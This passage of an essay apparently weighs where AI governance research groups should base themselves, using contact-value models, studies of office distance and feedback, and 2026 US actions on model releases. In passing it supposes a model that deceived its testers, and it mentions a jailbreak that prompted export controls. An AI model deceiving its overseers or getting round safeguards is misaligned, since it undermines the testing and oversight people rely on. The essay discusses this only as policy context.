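*How do travel costs shape collaboration?*, by Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, provides some evidence of how much contact distance removes. It found that collaborations between scientists increased by between 30% and 110% after a low-cost airline connected their locations. This means expensive travel had been preventing between about 23% and 52% of the collaborations that cheap travel allowed. A loss of half is near the top of that range, and the 7% loss at which A's choice would change is well below the bottom. However, writing papers together is different from briefing officials,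 and cheap flights don't remove all the obstacles that distance creates.

B would choose the capital over the lab city if being there reduced its lab contact by less than about 8%, and an access agreement might achieve that. If a lab sent B documents, answered its questions and arranged interviews by video, so that B lost only 5%, the capital would score 67 and the lab city 65. Living among lab staff might also make B a gentler critic, but this would change its choice only if it reduced the lab city's value to B by more than 19 units, or nearly a third.

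A serious weakness of the model is that it treats the number of contacts as known. The Brussels study showed that an office doesn't guarantee meetings, so a new group that enters 60 because it hopes to meet 60 people will get too favorable a result. The model also gives the sixtieth contact the same value as the first. If the first few lab contacts supply most of the useful facts, A could probably keep those contacts with a few visits a year, which strengthens the case for choosing the capital.

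### What it costs to split an organisation

With an office in each city, A would keep all its contacts and reach 80 units, and B would reach 70. That is 4 units more for A and 5 more for B than the better single site would give, so the second office is worth opening only if it costs less than that gain. A single London office would give the same totals if the officials were British and the lab was Google DeepMind.

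Two offices make more sense for an organisation with evenly divided needs. If it had 40 contacts of each kind, each worth 1 unit, and lost half of whichever kind it was far from, one office would give it 60 units and two would give it 80. Two offices would therefore be better if dividing the organisation lost it less than 20 units. Apollo Research, which tests models and briefs governments, is closer to this case than to either A or B.

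Poorer communication may matter more than rent and flights, though it is harder to see. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) studied software engineers at a firm with two headquarters buildings, where colleagues comment on one another's code. While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat together received 23.9% more comments than those on teams divided between the buildings, or 1.92 more per program. When the offices closed, about three-quarters of that gap disappeared. The lost comments were disproportionately ones that a machine-learning classifier predicted would be helpful and well reasoned.

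In a version of their paper from the previous December, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2025) found that a ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as being several states apart. An organisation that put its policy staff across town might therefore lose much of the feedback it would lose by putting them across the country, while gaining little access to policymakers. If it is going to split its staff at all, it may as well put the policy team in the city where it needs access.

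The comparison concerned people on the same team, so moving a whole policy team to Washington should do less damage than splitting one team between two cities. Sending even one person may also harm the work of the teammates who stay. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) reported that before the pandemic, a single distant teammate reduced feedback even among colleagues who still sat together, perhaps because their conversations moved online to include everyone.

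In a safety organisation, distance is most likely to disrupt communication between the person who ran an experiment and the person who explains it to officials. Suppose a Senate aide asks whether a model that deceived its testers would do the same in ordinary use. A policy adviser who works beside the experimenters can quickly ask them and learn which parts of the result they don't trust. An adviser in Washington whose colleagues are in London shares only a few working hours with them and is more likely to rely on the published summary, which may omit those doubts.

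Apollo Research reduces this risk by keeping its governance researchers with its technical staff. But on this evidence, it may be taking a larger risk by recruiting for the same technical teams in both London and San Francisco. In May, Apollo described a monitoring team in which one half does research, the other builds a product, and each relies on what the other learns. If Apollo splits those halves between the two cities, it could lose some of that feedback.

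Code review is narrow work, and nobody seems to have run a comparable study of policy researchers. Policy researchers might lose less, because they already exchange long written drafts, or more, because they can't test their work by running it, as programmers can. Group A starts at 80 units with two offices, so a 5% loss from the split would cancel its gain. The organisation with evenly divided needs could lose almost a quarter and still come out ahead.

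### If labs decide before laws can

People who expect AI to advance very quickly have another reason to prefer locating near labs. If the most important choices come within a year or two, companies may make them before any legislature passes a bill. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would probably take effect too late to affect those choices.

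This is a good objection to relying on Congress, but a weaker one to working near governments in general, because in the summer of 2026 the US executive branch moved about as fast as the labs.

On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. According to the German broadcaster DW, the department lifted the controls about three weeks later, after which Fable 5 returned worldwide. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July, OpenAI had the go-ahead for a general release.

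Within just over five weeks of the order, officials had changed when and to whom two leading labs released their best models, without a vote in Congress. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and the White House denied having approved or disapproved OpenAI's release. Whether or not this counts as licensing, a researcher who had dismissed Washington as too slow would have been wrong about those five weeks.

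However, speed doesn't make officials easier to reach. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed who had access to the framework for these reviews as unknown to outsiders. A think tank that opened in Washington in May would have had little chance of being consulted in June. Fast decisions favour people whom the decision-makers already trust, both in government and in labs. Anyone who expects the crucial choices very soon should therefore hesitate to move to a city where they know nobody, whether it is near policymakers or near labs.

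Work finished beforehand might have helped more. The dispute over Anthropic's models began when Amazon flagged a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Officials and companies had no agreed scale for judging when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify action. *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) cites one person familiar with the events who said such a scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. Researchers could have drafted one anywhere, but they would have needed to know how jailbreaks work and what would alarm the Commerce Department, so some contact with both companies and officials would have been valuable.

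The objection still mostly holds for AI systems that labs use internally. The June order concerns models that companies plan to release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that officials decide which of these the order covers based on the models' ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps if developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. A lab that used a model only to speed up its own research might have nothing to submit for months. If fast progress makes those months the most dangerous, people inside the company will make the important decisions, which will be about permissions and monitoring.

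The speed objection is mainly about which kind of governance research to do, and accepting it would not give Group A a good reason to move. Even if fast progress made each lab contact worth twice as much to the group and each official half as much, the capital would still score higher, 62 to 55, because Group A mostly advises officials. A group that has lost faith in that advice should first change what it works on, then choose a city to suit the new work.

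### What to ask before choosing a city

A founder could start by listing, by name where possible, the people whose decisions or information the first three projects will need. "Congress" and "the labs" are too vague to enter in the model. If the list has hardly any names, the group doesn't yet know enough to pick a city for access and would do better to start where its staff already live and spend some money on travel.

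For each name, the group can ask what living nearby would add to an email, a call or a visit every few months. Before signing a lease near a lab, it should find out whether it can get an access agreement. An existing contact can often say whether an official's office takes video calls from people it hasn't met.

Founders who want two offices should decide who would work in the smaller one and whom those people would need to talk to every day. If they would need to talk to a colleague in the other office, the founders are probably dividing the staff in the wrong way. Founders should also ask whom they would lose, since one specialist who can't move may be worth more than many contacts.

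Funders have an extra reason to be careful, because founders may move to be near them. A group that chooses San Francisco to please a funder there will seldom say so in its application. Funders can reduce this pressure by stating that they have no preferred city and by asking every applicant, including those who propose the Bay Area, whom their work depends on.

Funders have to judge a new hub differently because they can't list the contacts of organisations that don't exist yet. The discussion of *There should be more AI safety hubs* covers whether hubs should come before or after the demand for them, and suggests that Boston is long overdue for one while Seattle should wait for more momentum. For governance research, that momentum would have to include people who know how some government or industry works.

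A cheap trial could replace many of these guesses. A funder could pay for two or three researchers to spend three months in the proposed city, about as long as one of GovAI's fellowships, and have them record whom they met, what they learned and whether a call would have done as well. Some of the meetings would have happened anyway, so colleagues who stayed behind should keep the same record for comparison.
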